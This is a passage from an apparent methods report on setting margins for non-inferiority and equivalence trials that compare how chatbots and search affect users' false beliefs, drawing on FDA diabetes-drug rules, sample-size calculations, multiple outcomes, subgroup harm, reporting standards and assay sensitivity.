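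The agency went further and dropped the fixed ratios. In *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), a draft that replaced the rule, the FDA instead asks for at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug, with 1,500 patients taking it for a year or more and 500 for two years or more. At least 1,200 patients must be over 65 or have heart or kidney disease. A company may still have to rule out a specific degree of risk if the earlier data raise concern. Some companies still called the requirement unnecessarily large in their comments, according to the Pink Sheet's *Diabetes Drugs*.

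The FDA could relax the requirement because a decade of large trials had given it results to rely on, so the rule's withdrawal does not show that it had been pointless. Before 2008, the data on liraglutide, saxagliptin and alogliptin contained only 38, 40 and 18 relevant events. With 40 events in two equal groups, even an estimate of 1 has an interval from about 0.54 to 1.86, which is too wide to meet the looser limit. Studies of chatbots and beliefs have no comparable record of large trials, so the case for a numerical limit is stronger for them than it now is for diabetes drugs.

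### From a population to a single session

For beliefs, researchers can start from the number of people affected instead of a ratio that sounds reasonable, and work backwards:

margin per session = tolerable number of extra false beliefs / (people × sessions per person)

Suppose an election office plans to replace its search page with a chatbot. It expects 2 million people to use the page five times each during a campaign, or 10 million sessions in total. The office decides it could tolerate one extra false belief for every hundred users, or 20,000 in total. That is 0.002 extra false beliefs per session, or 0.2 per 100 sessions.

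The size of the trial depends on the margin, as shown below. The figures assume that each session leaves a person with at most one new false belief, that 5 in 100 search sessions leave one, that the chatbot and search are equally good, and that researchers want a 90% chance of showing non-inferiority.

| Margin, in extra false beliefs per 100 sessions | Extra false beliefs in 10 million sessions | People needed per group |
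|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100,000 | about 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 50,000 | about 40,000 |
| 0.2 | 20,000 | about 250,000 |

Agreement ratings carry more information than a count of believers, so a trial that uses them needs fewer people, but researchers have to convert the margin to the rating scale. If ratings follow a bell curve and the top 5% of searchers count as believers, shifting the average rating by only about 0.019 standard deviations raises that share to 5.2%. A trial with that margin would need about 58,000 people per group.

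Researchers can also convert a margin in standard deviations into a change in the share of believers. A margin of 0.10 standard deviations, like the one in several earlier examples, would let the share rise from 5% to about 6.1%, which is about 112,000 extra false beliefs over 10 million sessions. For a statement that 30% of searchers come to believe, the same margin would allow a rise to 33.6%, or about three times as many extra believers. A margin in standard deviations is therefore difficult to justify until researchers have worked out what it means for the particular statements in the trial.

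Few research teams can recruit half a million people. As a compromise modeled on the diabetes rule, the election office could rule out 1.0 extra false belief per 100 sessions before launch, using about 20,000 participants in total. After launch, it could randomly assign visitors to the chatbot or the search page until it had enough data to rule out 0.2 extra false beliefs per 100 sessions. This would expose some visitors to a risk that the first trial had not excluded, so the office would need a rule for stopping early.

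All the topics that the tolerable total covers must share it. Koessler and colleagues give an example from American rocket launches, where regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of debris, toxic release and blast. The regulators later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same in total. Likewise, if the office's 20,000 false beliefs must cover voting rules, candidates and ballot measures, a trial of voting rules alone can't use up the whole allowance. False beliefs also differ in seriousness. The office might accept many mistakes about a candidate's career but almost none about the date of the election, and would then need a separate margin for each. Any average can also hide harm confined to a few users, so such harm needs its own test.

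### Other grounds for a margin

The calculation depends on the first number, and there is no mathematical reason why 20,000 is tolerable and 40,000 is not. Researchers can justify a margin in other ways, but each has a weakness.

One approach is to set the margin at the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest difference that would matter to anyone. The trial of the web application for problem drinkers did something similar when it set its margin at half the difference that the investigators thought might matter clinically. This approach works well when the person harmed can judge the harm, as with a slight increase in pain, but less well for beliefs, because a shift too small for any individual to notice can still produce 112,000 believers in a large population.

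Researchers can also compare the margin with the effects of things that society already permits, such as advertising, political campaigns and news coverage. One-sided AI summaries on mock search pages moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so a margin of 0.10 standard deviations for attitudes would be less than half the effect of reading one such summary. Regulators in other industries make similar comparisons. Koessler and colleagues report that some have looked at the risks people accept when they drive, and that the American nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal. But people may put up with misleading advertising without finding it acceptable, because they can't stop it. A chatbot's effect is also added to the effect of advertising.

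Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and the limits are inconsistent. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a proper cost-benefit analysis instead, because its possible benefits are unlike those of any other industry. They acknowledge that this is extremely difficult.

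The people affected can also help set the margin. Researchers could show a panel of voters what different margins mean in practice and ask which they would accept. A question such as "If everyone found an answer two minutes faster, how many more people in every 1,000 would you accept getting the registration deadline wrong?" is easier to answer than one about standard deviations. Answers may still depend heavily on the wording, and the panel may lack people who rarely vote or don't speak the main language, even though a wrong answer could harm them most. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. A panel could similarly ask for a tighter margin for first-time voters.

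Researchers can check these methods against each other. If a panel accepts 2 extra errors per 1,000 sessions but the trial's margin of 0.10 standard deviations allows about 11, the researchers have to narrow the margin or explain why they overruled the panel.

### Who sets the margin

A wide margin is easier to meet, so a company that sells a chatbot has an incentive to choose one, as drug companies do. *Regulatory Scientific Advice on Non-Inferiority Drug Trials* examined the advice that Europe's drug regulator gave companies in 2008 and 2009. The regulator recommended a stricter margin in 40% of its responses about margins.

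Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set limits on risk, because the public bears the harm. Setting the limit in advance stops a company from deciding that its results are acceptable after it has seen them. But a fixed limit gives the company a stronger reason to produce a low estimate of the risk. It could choose easy questions, test people right away, before they have acted on a mistake, or leave out the topics on which its model does worst. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors.

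The diabetes rule dealt with part of this problem by having an independent committee decide which patients had suffered a heart attack or stroke, without knowing which treatment each patient had received. In a chatbot trial, people unconnected with the developer could choose the false statements before anyone sees how the chatbot answers questions about them.

Involving outsiders does not remove conflicts of interest. Speakers from four drug companies addressed the committee that reviewed the diabetes rule, although the industry representative had no vote and the patient and consumer representatives did. Medical experts on such trials often have ties to industry too. Granger and Sharma (2020), in *Impact of Regulatory Guidance on Evaluating Cardiovascular Risk of New Glucose-Lowering Therapies*, list research contracts, fees or grants from numerous companies. Their review reports the harms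 that the trials found as well as the benefits, so these ties did not necessarily distort it, but readers can take the ties into account only because Granger and Sharma disclosed them.

Studies of beliefs raise further conflicts of interest. Google runs both a search engine and a chatbot, so it has an interest in the comparator as well as in the product under test. A government might want to classify criticism of its policies as false belief. Academics who have spent a year on a trial would usually prefer a clear result to an inconclusive one. It is probably best for a public body to set the margin after consulting the people affected, and for a separate team to run the trial. If the team publishes the whole interval, anyone who disagrees with the margin can apply a different one.

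### The number of sessions

Even a strict margin per session does not limit the total harm. Suppose that search leaves 5.0 new false beliefs per 100 sessions and AI leaves 5.5. The ratio is 1.1, which is small compared with the limits for diabetes drugs. But if AI replaces search in 10 million sessions, it adds 0.005 × 10 million = 50,000 false beliefs.

Now suppose that asking a chatbot is so easy that people also start 10 million sessions that would not otherwise have taken place. AI then leaves 0.055 × 20 million = 1,100,000 new false beliefs, compared with 500,000 under search, an increase of 600,000. In general,

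extra false beliefs = replaced sessions × (AI rate − search rate) + new sessions × AI rate

Only 100,000 of the 600,000 additional false beliefs come from AI being less accurate than search. A chatbot as accurate as search would still add 500,000. To add none, a chatbot would need a rate of 2.5 per 100 sessions, half that of search. The formula leaves out any false beliefs that people would have acquired if they had looked nothing up. If they would have picked up 1 per 100 sessions from other sources, the new sessions add 450,000 instead of 550,000, and the total increase is 500,000.

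Other industries consider the amount of use when choosing units for their safety limits. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, the probability of a catastrophic failure should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. Britain's nuclear regulator sets limits per plant per year. If people fly twice as much, the expected number of crashes doubles even though every flight stays within the limit. A margin per session works like the aviation limit. A margin per person per year also covers the extra use, but testing it requires a trial that gives people access to a chatbot for months and lets them decide how often to use it.

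Extra sessions also have benefits, and omitting them would be as misleading as omitting the harm. Suppose search corrects 12 existing false beliefs per 100 sessions and AI corrects 11.

| | Search, 10 million sessions | AI, 10 million sessions | AI, 20 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New false beliefs | 500,000 | 550,000 | 1,100,000 |
| False beliefs corrected | 1,200,000 | 1,100,000 | 2,200,000 |
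| Net change in false beliefs | −700,000 | −550,000 | −1,100,000 |

AI is worse than search on both measures in each session. If it only replaces search, the population ends up with 150,000 more false beliefs than it would have had, but if it also doubles the number of sessions, it leaves the population with 400,000 fewer.

The conclusion depends on treating a new false belief and a correction as equally important. Compared with search, 20 million AI sessions create 600,000 more false beliefs and correct 1,000,000 more, so AI does more harm than good if creating a false belief is more than about 1.7 times as bad as correcting one is good. The people who benefit may also be different from those who are misled. An election office could reasonably decide that no number of corrected misconceptions about candidates makes up for sending some voters to the wrong polling station.

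The number of new sessions has to be measured. In the BallotBot experiment, chatbot users were about 70% more likely than guide readers to go on to another ballot measure. But that was a single optional click at the end of a survey, so we can't use it to estimate how much more people would look up over a year. Household browsing logs can't establish how many sessions are new either.

### Repeated use

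Most trials test a single session, while many people use chatbots every week. If each session concerned a new topic, the harm would add up. Someone with 50 sessions a year would acquire an average of 2.75 false beliefs if they used AI, compared with 2.5 if they used search.

Repeated sessions on the same topic are more complicated, because people can acquire a false belief, lose it and acquire it again. Suppose that each week a share *p* of those who don't hold the belief come to hold it, and a share *f* of those who hold it give it up. The share of believers, *x*, stops changing when as many people join as leave, so *p*(1 − *x*) = *f* × *x*, which gives

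*x* = *p* / (*p* + *f*)

If 20% of believers give up the belief each week, the share of people who hold it settles at 0.050 / 0.250 = 20.0% for search and 0.055 / 0.255 = 21.6% for AI. The gap grows from half a percentage point after one session to 1.6 points in the long run, so a margin for a single session would have to be about a third of the tolerable long-run difference.

The result is sensitive to *f*. Trials that retested people suggest that the effects of one session fade quickly. The chatbots' effects were no longer detectable after 45 days in the HPV trial and after about a week in the BallotBot trial. But these trials measured intentions and correct answers, and false beliefs may fade faster or more slowly. They also tested brief use, after which most people had no reason to return to the subject, whereas a regular user may see the same false claim again before forgetting it.

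Habits can change *p* as well. Someone who has had a hundred good answers may stop checking the next one. If that raised AI's rate from 5.5 to 8 per 100, the share of believers would settle at 0.08 / 0.28 = 28.6%, which a trial of first-time users would not have predicted. Researchers could measure this by running a longer version of the trial that blocked regular users' access to AI and adding a test of what people believe.

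The FDA faced the same problem, since people take diabetes drugs for years. In its 2008 rule, it suggested trials of at least two years instead of the usual three to six months, and Yanoff warns in slides that a very large but short trial would miss risks that take time to appear. Observing 8,000 patients for six months yields as many patient-years as observing 2,000 for two years, but only the longer trial can detect harm that begins in the second year. Researchers studying chatbots have tended to recruit thousands of people for half an hour. To study repeated exposure, it would be more informative to give a few thousand people access for several months.

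### Errors that everyone shares

Two tools with the same average error rate can produce very different totals. If a million people look up the same question and each has a probability *p* of coming away with a false belief, the expected number of false beliefs is a million times *p*. How far the actual number may stray from this depends on whether the same people's sources go wrong together:

variance of the total = *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*]

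Here *N* is the number of people and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between any two people's errors. The correlation is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if either everyone or nobody acquires the false belief.

With *p* = 0.055 and a million people, the expected number misled is 55,000. If errors are independent, the standard deviation is only about 230, so the total will almost certainly be close to that. With a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation is about 23,000. On most questions, the number misled would then differ from the average by thousands, and on a few it could be twice the average or more. Adding users doesn't reduce this variation relative to the average, because they all depend on the same source.

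Searchers' errors are usually less alike than AI users' errors because searchers choose different words and links, though a phrase such as "engineered famine" can lead many of them to unreliable sites. The study that repeated health queries during May 2026 found only minor differences in Google's AI summaries within each country, so people who ask the same question probably tend to read similar answers. If models from different companies also make the same mistakes, asking a second chatbot won't reveal the error, and *ρ* has to cover the users of all those models.

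False beliefs can do more damage when many people share the same one. If 50,000 voters all believe the same falsehood about the candidates, it could decide a close election, whereas 50,000 different falsehoods may largely cancel out in the vote. Friends are also less likely to correct each other when they have all read the same answer. According to Koessler and colleagues, many regulators in other industries set one limit for the risk that an individual dies and another for accidents that kill a group of people at once. A chatbot trial could likewise have two margins, one for the average number of false beliefs and one for the spread of any single falsehood.

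Shared errors also affect how many questions a trial needs. With *ρ* = 0.01, the share of users misled varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. Even with a million participants, a trial that used one question could not establish whether the chatbot's usual rate is 5.0 or 5.5 per 100. With 100 questions, the uncertainty from this source falls to about 0.23 points, and with 500 to about 0.1. To compare a chatbot with search within a margin of half a point, researchers therefore need hundreds of questions as well as tens of thousands of participants.

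## Testing against the margin

After setting a margin, researchers need a rule for deciding whether the data meet it, and enough participants to give a harmless chatbot a good chance of passing. In the examples below, differences are in standard deviations, and a negative number means that chatbot users know less than searchers. For false belief, a positive number means that chatbot users believe more falsehoods than searchers.

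### The one-sided test and the two one-sided tests

A non-inferiority test measures how far the estimate lies above the margin, in units of its standard error (SE):

*z* = (estimate + Δ) / SE

The chatbot passes if *z* is greater than 1.96. If its true shortfall equals the margin, it passes about one time in 40. The invented large trial in the first section had about 2,100 people per group, so its standard error was about 0.031. With an estimate of −0.02 and a margin of 0.10, *z* = 0.08 / 0.031 = 2.6, and the chatbot passes. This test is equivalent to checking whether the lower end of the 95% interval is above −0.10.

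Equivalence needs a second test, against the upper margin:

*z*_lower = (estimate + Δ) / SE, which must be above 1.96

*z*_upper = (estimate − Δ) / SE, which must be below −1.96

In the same trial, *z*_upper = −0.12 / 0.031 = −3.9, so the two tools are also equivalent. Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests, or TOST. Running two tests doesn't raise the error rate, because both have to succeed and the true difference can't lie beyond both margins at once.

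Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, applies the procedure to a replication of a study in which people who saw organic food judged moral offences much more harshly (*d* = 0.81). In the replication, 95 people in a control group gave an average judgement of 5.25 on a 7-point scale, and 89 people who saw organic food gave 5.22. With a margin of 0.384 points, the two test statistics were 3.14 and −2.69. Both are well past the critical value, so the replication ruled out effects larger than 0.384 points in either direction.

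Lakens allows each test a 5% error rate, which corresponds to a critical value of about 1.65 and a 90% interval instead of the 95% one used here. If the large trial's estimate had been −0.045, the 90% interval would have started at −0.096 and the 95% interval at −0.106, so the chatbot would have passed only with the 90% interval.

A trial can also show that a chatbot is worse than search by more than the margin. This is a stronger finding than "non-inferiority not shown", which may only mean that the trial was inconclusive. Isager recommends three-sided testing, which can distinguish these outcomes by checking whether the difference lies below, within or above the margins. It does not raise error rates or reduce statistical power.

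### The Bayesian rule

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution representing researchers' beliefs about the difference before the trial, and updates it with the data. A 95% credible interval contains the difference with 95% probability, given the prior and the statistical model. The usual decision rule compares this interval with a region of practical equivalence, the range of differences that researchers treat as negligible. With a region from −0.10 to 0.10, the rule works as follows.

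| 95% credible interval | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| −0.08 to 0.04 | Accept equivalence | The whole interval lies inside the region |
| −0.09 to −0.01 | Accept equivalence | The deficit is probably real, but negligible |
| −0.17 to −0.05 | Undecided | The deficit may or may not be negligible |
| −0.27 to 0.23 | Undecided | The interval extends beyond the region on both sides |
| −0.30 to −0.12 | Reject equivalence | The whole interval lies outside the region |

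The fourth row is the small trial from the first section, with 120 people per group. Its interval is centred near zero, but with a very flat prior, the probability that the difference lies inside the region is only about 56%.

The prior can decide the result when there are few data. Suppose the researchers in that small trial had instead used a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. The credible interval would shrink to about −0.09 to 0.09, and the rule would accept equivalence. However, 95% of that prior lies between −0.098 and 0.098, so the rule would have accepted equivalence without any data. Readers can check for this problem by applying the rule to the prior alone.

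The choice of interval can matter too. Many researchers use the highest-density interval, which contains the values with the highest probability density. *The HDI + ROPE Decision Rule Is Logically Incoherent* criticises this form of the rule but argues that it can be repaired. One problem is that a highest-density interval depends on the scale, so researchers who analyse an odds ratio and researchers who analyse its logarithm could reach different decisions from the same data and equivalent regions. An interval that leaves 2.5% of the probability on each side avoids this problem, and for a bell-shaped distribution the two intervals are the same.

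### How many people a trial needs

The sample size follows from the non-inferiority test in a few steps.

1. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/*n*).
2. The chatbot passes if the estimate is above −Δ + 1.96 × SE.
3. If the chatbot and search are equally good, 90% of estimates will fall above −1.28 × SE.
4. The trial therefore has a 90% chance of success, or 90% power, when −1.28 × SE equals −Δ + 1.96 × SE. This means that Δ must be 3.24 standard errors.

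Substituting √(2/*n*) for the standard error and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2 × (*z*_α + *z*_power)² / Δ²

where *z*_α is 1.96 for a one-sided error rate of 2.5% and *z*_power is 1.28 for 90% power. Because the margin is squared, halving it quadruples the number of people.

| Margin | Non-inferiority, no true difference | Non-inferiority, true deficit of 0.02 | Equivalence, no true difference |
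|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 525 | 650 | 650 |
| 0.10 | 2,100 | 3,300 | 2,600 |
| 0.05 | 8,400 | 23,300 | 10,400 |

All sample sizes are per group. Testing for equivalence takes more people than testing against a single margin because the trial can fail at either margin. To keep the total chance of failure at 10%, researchers allow 5% at each margin, which replaces 1.28 in the formula with 1.645. With 2,100 people per group, a trial with a margin of 0.10 would have only about an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

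The middle column assumes that the chatbot is slightly worse than search but still acceptable. The expected estimate is then closer to the margin, so researchers have to replace Δ in the formula with Δ minus the deficit. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) uses the same substitution to get a first approximation for equivalence trials, then refines it by computer. A deficit of 0.02 is a fifth of a margin of 0.10 and two-fifths of a margin of 0.05. A trial with 2,100 people per group and a margin of 0.10 has a 74% chance of success if the true deficit is 0.02, and 37% if it is 0.05. Researchers who assume no difference will often run a trial that is too small to show that a slightly worse chatbot is within the margin.

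Measuring beliefs before the session can reduce these sample sizes. If scores before and after have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the first score multiplies the required sample by 1 − *r*². A correlation of 0.6 lowers 2,100 to about 1,350. These figures include only people who finish, so researchers have to recruit extra to allow for dropouts.

Groups need not be equal in size. If one group costs more per participant, as a human comparator may compared with a chatbot, it can save money to put more people in the cheaper group. As a rule of thumb, the ratio of group sizes should be the square root of the cost ratio. In Shieh's illustration, for example, each person in one group costs four times as much as each person in the other. The cheapest design with 80% power has 65 people in the expensive group and 128 in the cheaper one, and costs 388 units. A design with 54 and 216 people has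 the same power but costs 432 units.

When researchers have no theoretical or practical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests setting it at the smallest effect they have the resources to test. With 100 people per group and 80% power, that gives a margin of 0.41 standard deviations. The European Medicines Agency, however, rejects margins chosen to fit a trial's resources.

### Several outcomes

A trial of how AI affects beliefs usually has several outcomes, such as knowledge, belief in false statements and trust. The researchers have to say in advance on which of these outcomes the chatbot must meet the margin.

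Requiring every outcome to pass doesn't increase the risk of a false conclusion, so the FDA's guidance on trials with multiple outcomes lists this design among those that need no statistical adjustment. It does reduce power. If each outcome has a 90% chance of passing and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them pass is 81% with two outcomes, 73% with three and 59% with five. At a margin of 0.10, restoring the overall chance to 90% with three outcomes takes about 2,850 people per group instead of 2,100. The loss of power is smaller when outcomes are correlated, as knowledge and false belief probably are.

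If passing on any one outcome is enough, the risk of a false conclusion rises instead. Suppose a chatbot falls short of search by exactly the margin on every outcome. It has a 2.5% chance of passing on a single outcome, but a 9.6% chance of passing on at least one of four independent outcomes, and a 22% chance with ten. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, quotes the FDA's warning that the error rate can rise "well beyond the 2.5 percent standard" as the number of outcomes grows. The simplest correction is to divide the 2.5% by the number of outcomes, which gives each test an error rate of 0.5% when there are five. The study then needs almost 3,000 people per group to have a 90% chance of passing on a given outcome.

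This correction only guards against passing a test by chance. A chatbot might match search on knowledge, trust and reading time but seriously raise belief in false statements. It would almost certainly pass at least one test, and correctly, however strict the correction. If the researchers had said that passing any one test would count as "no worse than search", they would be reassuring people about a harmful product without making a statistical error. A claim of safety should therefore require the chatbot to pass the test for every outcome on which it could plausibly do harm.

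*Clinical Equivalence and Non-Inferiority* (Mahon, Chambers and Taylor, 2020) is a draft report for NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. It recommends against concluding non-inferiority if the evidence on any important outcome is unfavourable, inconclusive or missing. It also recommends that diagnostic tests meet separate margins for sensitivity, the share of ill people a test detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. For a chatbot, the counterparts are users' agreement with true statements and their rejection of false ones. A single score that subtracts agreement with false statements from agreement with true ones would not change if the chatbot raised both by the same amount.

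Researchers can also test outcomes in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 2.5% significance level, because later tests count only if the earlier ones succeed. The European Medicines Agency wants researchers to test whether a drug works at all before testing whether it works nearly as well as another. A chatbot trial could test false belief first, then non-inferiority for knowledge, then superiority for knowledge. A failure on false belief would then rule out any claim about knowledge. If false belief came last, a company could announce success on both knowledge tests even if the chatbot failed the test on false belief.

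### Harm that the average hides

Passing on every outcome still says nothing about how the effects are distributed. Suppose that, compared with search, a chatbot lowers false belief by 0.05 standard deviations in 95% of users and raises it by 0.95 in the other 5%. The average effect is

0.95 × (−0.05) + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0

The chatbot is equivalent to search on average, and a larger trial would only confirm this more precisely. Yet among a million users, 50,000 would become much more misinformed. This would barely show in the overall spread of scores, which would grow by only about 2%, within the range of chance for a trial with 2,100 people per group.

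Researchers can look for such harm by giving a subgroup its own margin, comparing the upper tails of the two groups' false-belief scores, or counting the people whose beliefs changed a lot. To compare these methods, suppose that the chatbot harms only people with little experience of searching online, who make up a tenth of participants, and that it harms half of them. Suppose also that scores follow a bell curve, that those before and after a search session have a correlation of 0.8, and that search does not change the average. The last column shows how many people each group needs for a 90% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary significance test.

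| Measure of false belief | Search | Chatbot | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all participants | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
| Average of the inexperienced tenth | 0 | 0.45 | about 1,200 |
| Share whose score rises by more than 1 standard deviation | 5.7% | 6.9% | about 7,900 |
| Share above the score that 5% of searchers exceed | 5.0% | 5.5% | about 42,000 |

The subgroup analysis is by far the most efficient, but it works only if researchers know in advance which subgroups to examine. If they test a harmless chatbot on 2,100 people per group and then split them into ten equal subgroups, the chatbot has about an 81% chance of appearing worse than search by more than 0.10 in at least one subgroup. Researchers therefore need to name a few subgroups in advance and give a reason for each. For example, Aslett found that people with lower digital literacy tended to get worse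 search results, which would be a reason to name them as a subgroup.

Ruling out harm in a subgroup also takes many more participants than detecting a large harm. A margin of 0.10 requires 2,100 people per group from the subgroup. If the subgroup is a tenth of the sample, the whole trial needs 21,000 per group. A margin of 0.20 would reduce that to about 5,250, but it would give the people most at risk the weakest protection. It is better to oversample the subgroup and weight the results when estimating the overall average.

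Tail measures don't require researchers to identify anyone in advance. But most people with extreme scores after the session already had extreme scores before it, which makes it hard to detect the few whom the chatbot pushed into the tail. Counting large changes instead removes much of this problem and needs about a fifth as many people. In the example, though, 5.7% of people who used search also moved by more than a standard deviation, because people answer inconsistently and sometimes change their minds for other reasons. Only the chatbot group's excess over the search group, about 1.3 people per 100, is therefore evidence of harm.

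A chatbot trial can use the average for its main test and a count of people who cross a threshold as a separate safety test with its own margin. The European Medicines Agency advises against turning a continuous measure into such a count, because the count is less sensitive. That is sound advice for detecting a shift that affects everyone, but the count is more sensitive to harm that leaves the average unchanged. If the margin were one additional large change per 100 people, for example, the safety test would need about 11,300 people per group.

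### Fixing the plan and changing it

If researchers make any of these choices after seeing the data, they have a chance to obtain the result they want. The margin is the most obvious example, because any trial can show non-inferiority if the margin is chosen last. In the worked example on benefits, the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.01, so the chatbot failed with a margin of 0.08 but would have passed with 0.10.

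Riesthuis reviewed psychology studies that tested whether an effect exceeded a minimum size of interest, and found that researchers often gave no adequate reason for the minimum. Some set it after collecting the data, and in other cases it was unclear when they had set it. A preregistration, which is a public, time-stamped plan, shows when the minimum was set. For a chatbot trial, it should specify the comparator, outcomes, margins, error rates, sample size, order of tests and subgroups.

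Changing a trial's objective from non-inferiority to superiority is fairly easy to justify, because superiority amounts to non-inferiority with a margin of zero. If the whole interval lies above −0.10, researchers can then check whether it also lies above zero. The European Medicines Agency accepts this if the plan includes both tests and if it controls the error rate across all the trial's outcomes.

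The reverse change, from superiority to non-inferiority, is usually an attempt to rescue a failed trial, and the agency considers it rarely acceptable. The researchers will probably not have set a margin beforehand, and the comparator may be unsuitable. The trial may also be too small. A trial designed to detect an advantage of 0.20 with 90% power has 525 people per group. If the observed difference is zero, the confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.12, so the trial can't establish non-inferiority with a margin of 0.10.

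The agency's older guidance, from 2000, was more permissive. According to Mahon and colleagues, it let researchers switch to non-inferiority if they had set a margin in advance or could justify one afterwards, and if the trial met the standards of a non-inferiority trial. Mahon and colleagues would let researchers reuse data from a superiority trial, but only with close scrutiny of the margin.

The agency warns that recalculating the sample size midway from the trial's own data can substantially raise the error rate in non-inferiority and equivalence trials, even if the researchers don't know which participants were in which group. It advises against doing so without special statistical methods. Researchers who are unsure how widely scores will vary can run a separate pilot study instead.

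### What the report of a trial must contain

Even a sound trial is hard to judge if its report leaves out the plan. *Non-inferiority trials* found that in 43% of the medical reports it reviewed, the confidence interval did not match the error rate, or it was unclear whether it did. Readers could not tell how strict the test had been. Nevertheless, 79% of the reports concluded that the new treatment was non-inferior.

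Medical journals ask researchers to follow CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials that has an extension for non-inferiority and equivalence trials. The extension dates from 2006 and was last revised in 2012. The *CONSORT 2025 Statement* has since updated the main checklist, which now has 30 items, seven of them new, and a section on open science. ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a guide for clinical researchers, lists the extension among those to use with the main checklist. Mahon and colleagues reproduce the extension's checklist and would treat any trial that omits required information as low quality. The extension's main additions apply to chatbot trials as follows.

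| The extension asks for | In a trial of a chatbot against search |
|---|---|
| The type of trial, in the title or abstract | "Non-inferiority" or "equivalence" instead of "as good as" |
| Similarity to the trials that established the comparator's effect | Topics, participants, version of search and timing of the quiz, set beside those of earlier trials of search |
| The margin and the reason for it | The margin in standard deviations and in quiz questions or numbers of believers |
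| A sample size based on the margin | The error rate, the power and the true difference that researchers assumed |
| The type of confidence interval | A two-sided 95% interval for every outcome |
| Planned and exploratory analyses | Subgroups and counts of large changes, each labelled as one or the other |

The extension also suggests a figure that shows each interval against its margin, which is particularly useful when results differ across outcomes. In a trial with 2,100 people per group and margins of 0.10, chatbot users might score 0.02 lower on knowledge, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.04, and 0.05 higher on false belief, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.11. Neither difference is significant, but the chatbot is non-inferior only for knowledge. An abstract that reported only the knowledge result would be accurate, but most readers would conclude that the chatbot was non-inferior on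 both outcomes.

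## Showing that the trial could have detected a difference

A chatbot can pass a test with a sensible margin because the trial was run carelessly. If participants in both groups click through without reading, they finish with similar beliefs, and the measured difference between chatbot and search is close to zero however misleading the chatbot is. A result of "no worse than search" therefore means little unless the trial had assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference of a given size if one exists.

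Under the FDA's definition, a non-inferiority trial has assay sensitivity if the old drug would have beaten a placebo by at least M1 had the trial included a placebo group. Since 1985, American regulations have required companies that report two drugs as similar to assess whether the trial could have detected a difference, because similar results can mean that both drugs worked or that neither did.

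### Why carelessness helps

When a trial is meant to show that a new drug is better, patients forgetting their pills or doctors recording outcomes badly can make the trial fail, because the two groups look more alike. In a non-inferiority trial, the same faults help the new drug pass, because they bring the estimated difference closer to zero.

The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), an international guideline, warns that researchers running a non-inferiority trial may have much less incentive to prevent such faults. Even a conscientious doctor who knows that every patient is taking an active drug may tend to read borderline blood pressures as normal. Similarly, graders who know that everybody in a chatbot trial did some research may give vague written answers the benefit of the doubt.

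If a trial finds a difference between two treatments, that finding is evidence of assay sensitivity, the trial's ability to detect such a difference. A finding that the treatments are similar provides no such evidence, so researchers have to supply it another way.

### What regulators accept as support

When a trial has no placebo group, the FDA judges whether it could have detected a difference by looking at the record of earlier trials, the new trial's similarity to them, and the quality of the new trial.

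Earlier trials must have regularly detected the comparator's effect. This is easy to show for many infections, because far more patients recover with treatment than without it. It is harder for depression and pain. The European Medicines Agency accepts that the standard drugs work, but many patients improve on placebo, the amount of improvement varies, and the drugs' effects are often small, so even well-run trials often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. If an antidepressant beats placebo in only half of its trials, a new drug with no effect could look as good as the antidepressant in a trial run under the conditions of the other half. In fields like these, the agency advises against a non-inferiority trial without a placebo group. If a placebo is not feasible, showing superiority to the existing drug may be the only option.

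Research on beliefs currently looks more like research on depression than on infections. Searching has taught people about established political topics but made them worse at judging new false stories. Few trials have included people who looked nothing up, so most topics have no known record of trials regularly detecting an effect. Because of the constancy assumption, even a good record would apply only to trials of a similar design.

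Researchers can judge the quality of a trial only once it is over, but the European agency wants them to plan the assessment in the protocol. In a two-group trial, they should compare the comparator group with those in earlier trials, looking at the results, the spread of scores, the kinds of participants, departures from the protocol and missing data. Suppose searchers' scores rose by 0.30 standard deviations between the first and second quiz in earlier trials but by only 0.05 in the new one. The margin may no longer be appropriate, because researchers set it on the assumption that search teaches people more than it did here.

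### What blurs differences in trials of beliefs

Inattention is probably the most common problem in online studies. Suppose that chatbot users who do the task properly learn 0.15 standard deviations less than searchers, which exceeds a margin of 0.10. Now suppose that only 60% of each group does the task and the rest click through without reading. Those who click through learn nothing from either tool, so the difference among them is zero. The average difference becomes

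0.60 × (−0.15) + 0.40 × 0 = −0.09

The chatbot has not changed, but its deficit is now inside the margin. The table shows how often it would pass.

| Share who do the task | Expected difference | Chance of passing, 2,100 per group | Chance of passing, 10,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.15 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | −0.12 | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | −0.09 | 5% | 11% |
| 40% | −0.06 | 25% | 81% |

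If participants' inattention shrinks the expected difference until it falls inside the equivalence margin, a larger sample makes a false finding of equivalence more likely, even though larger samples normally reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion.

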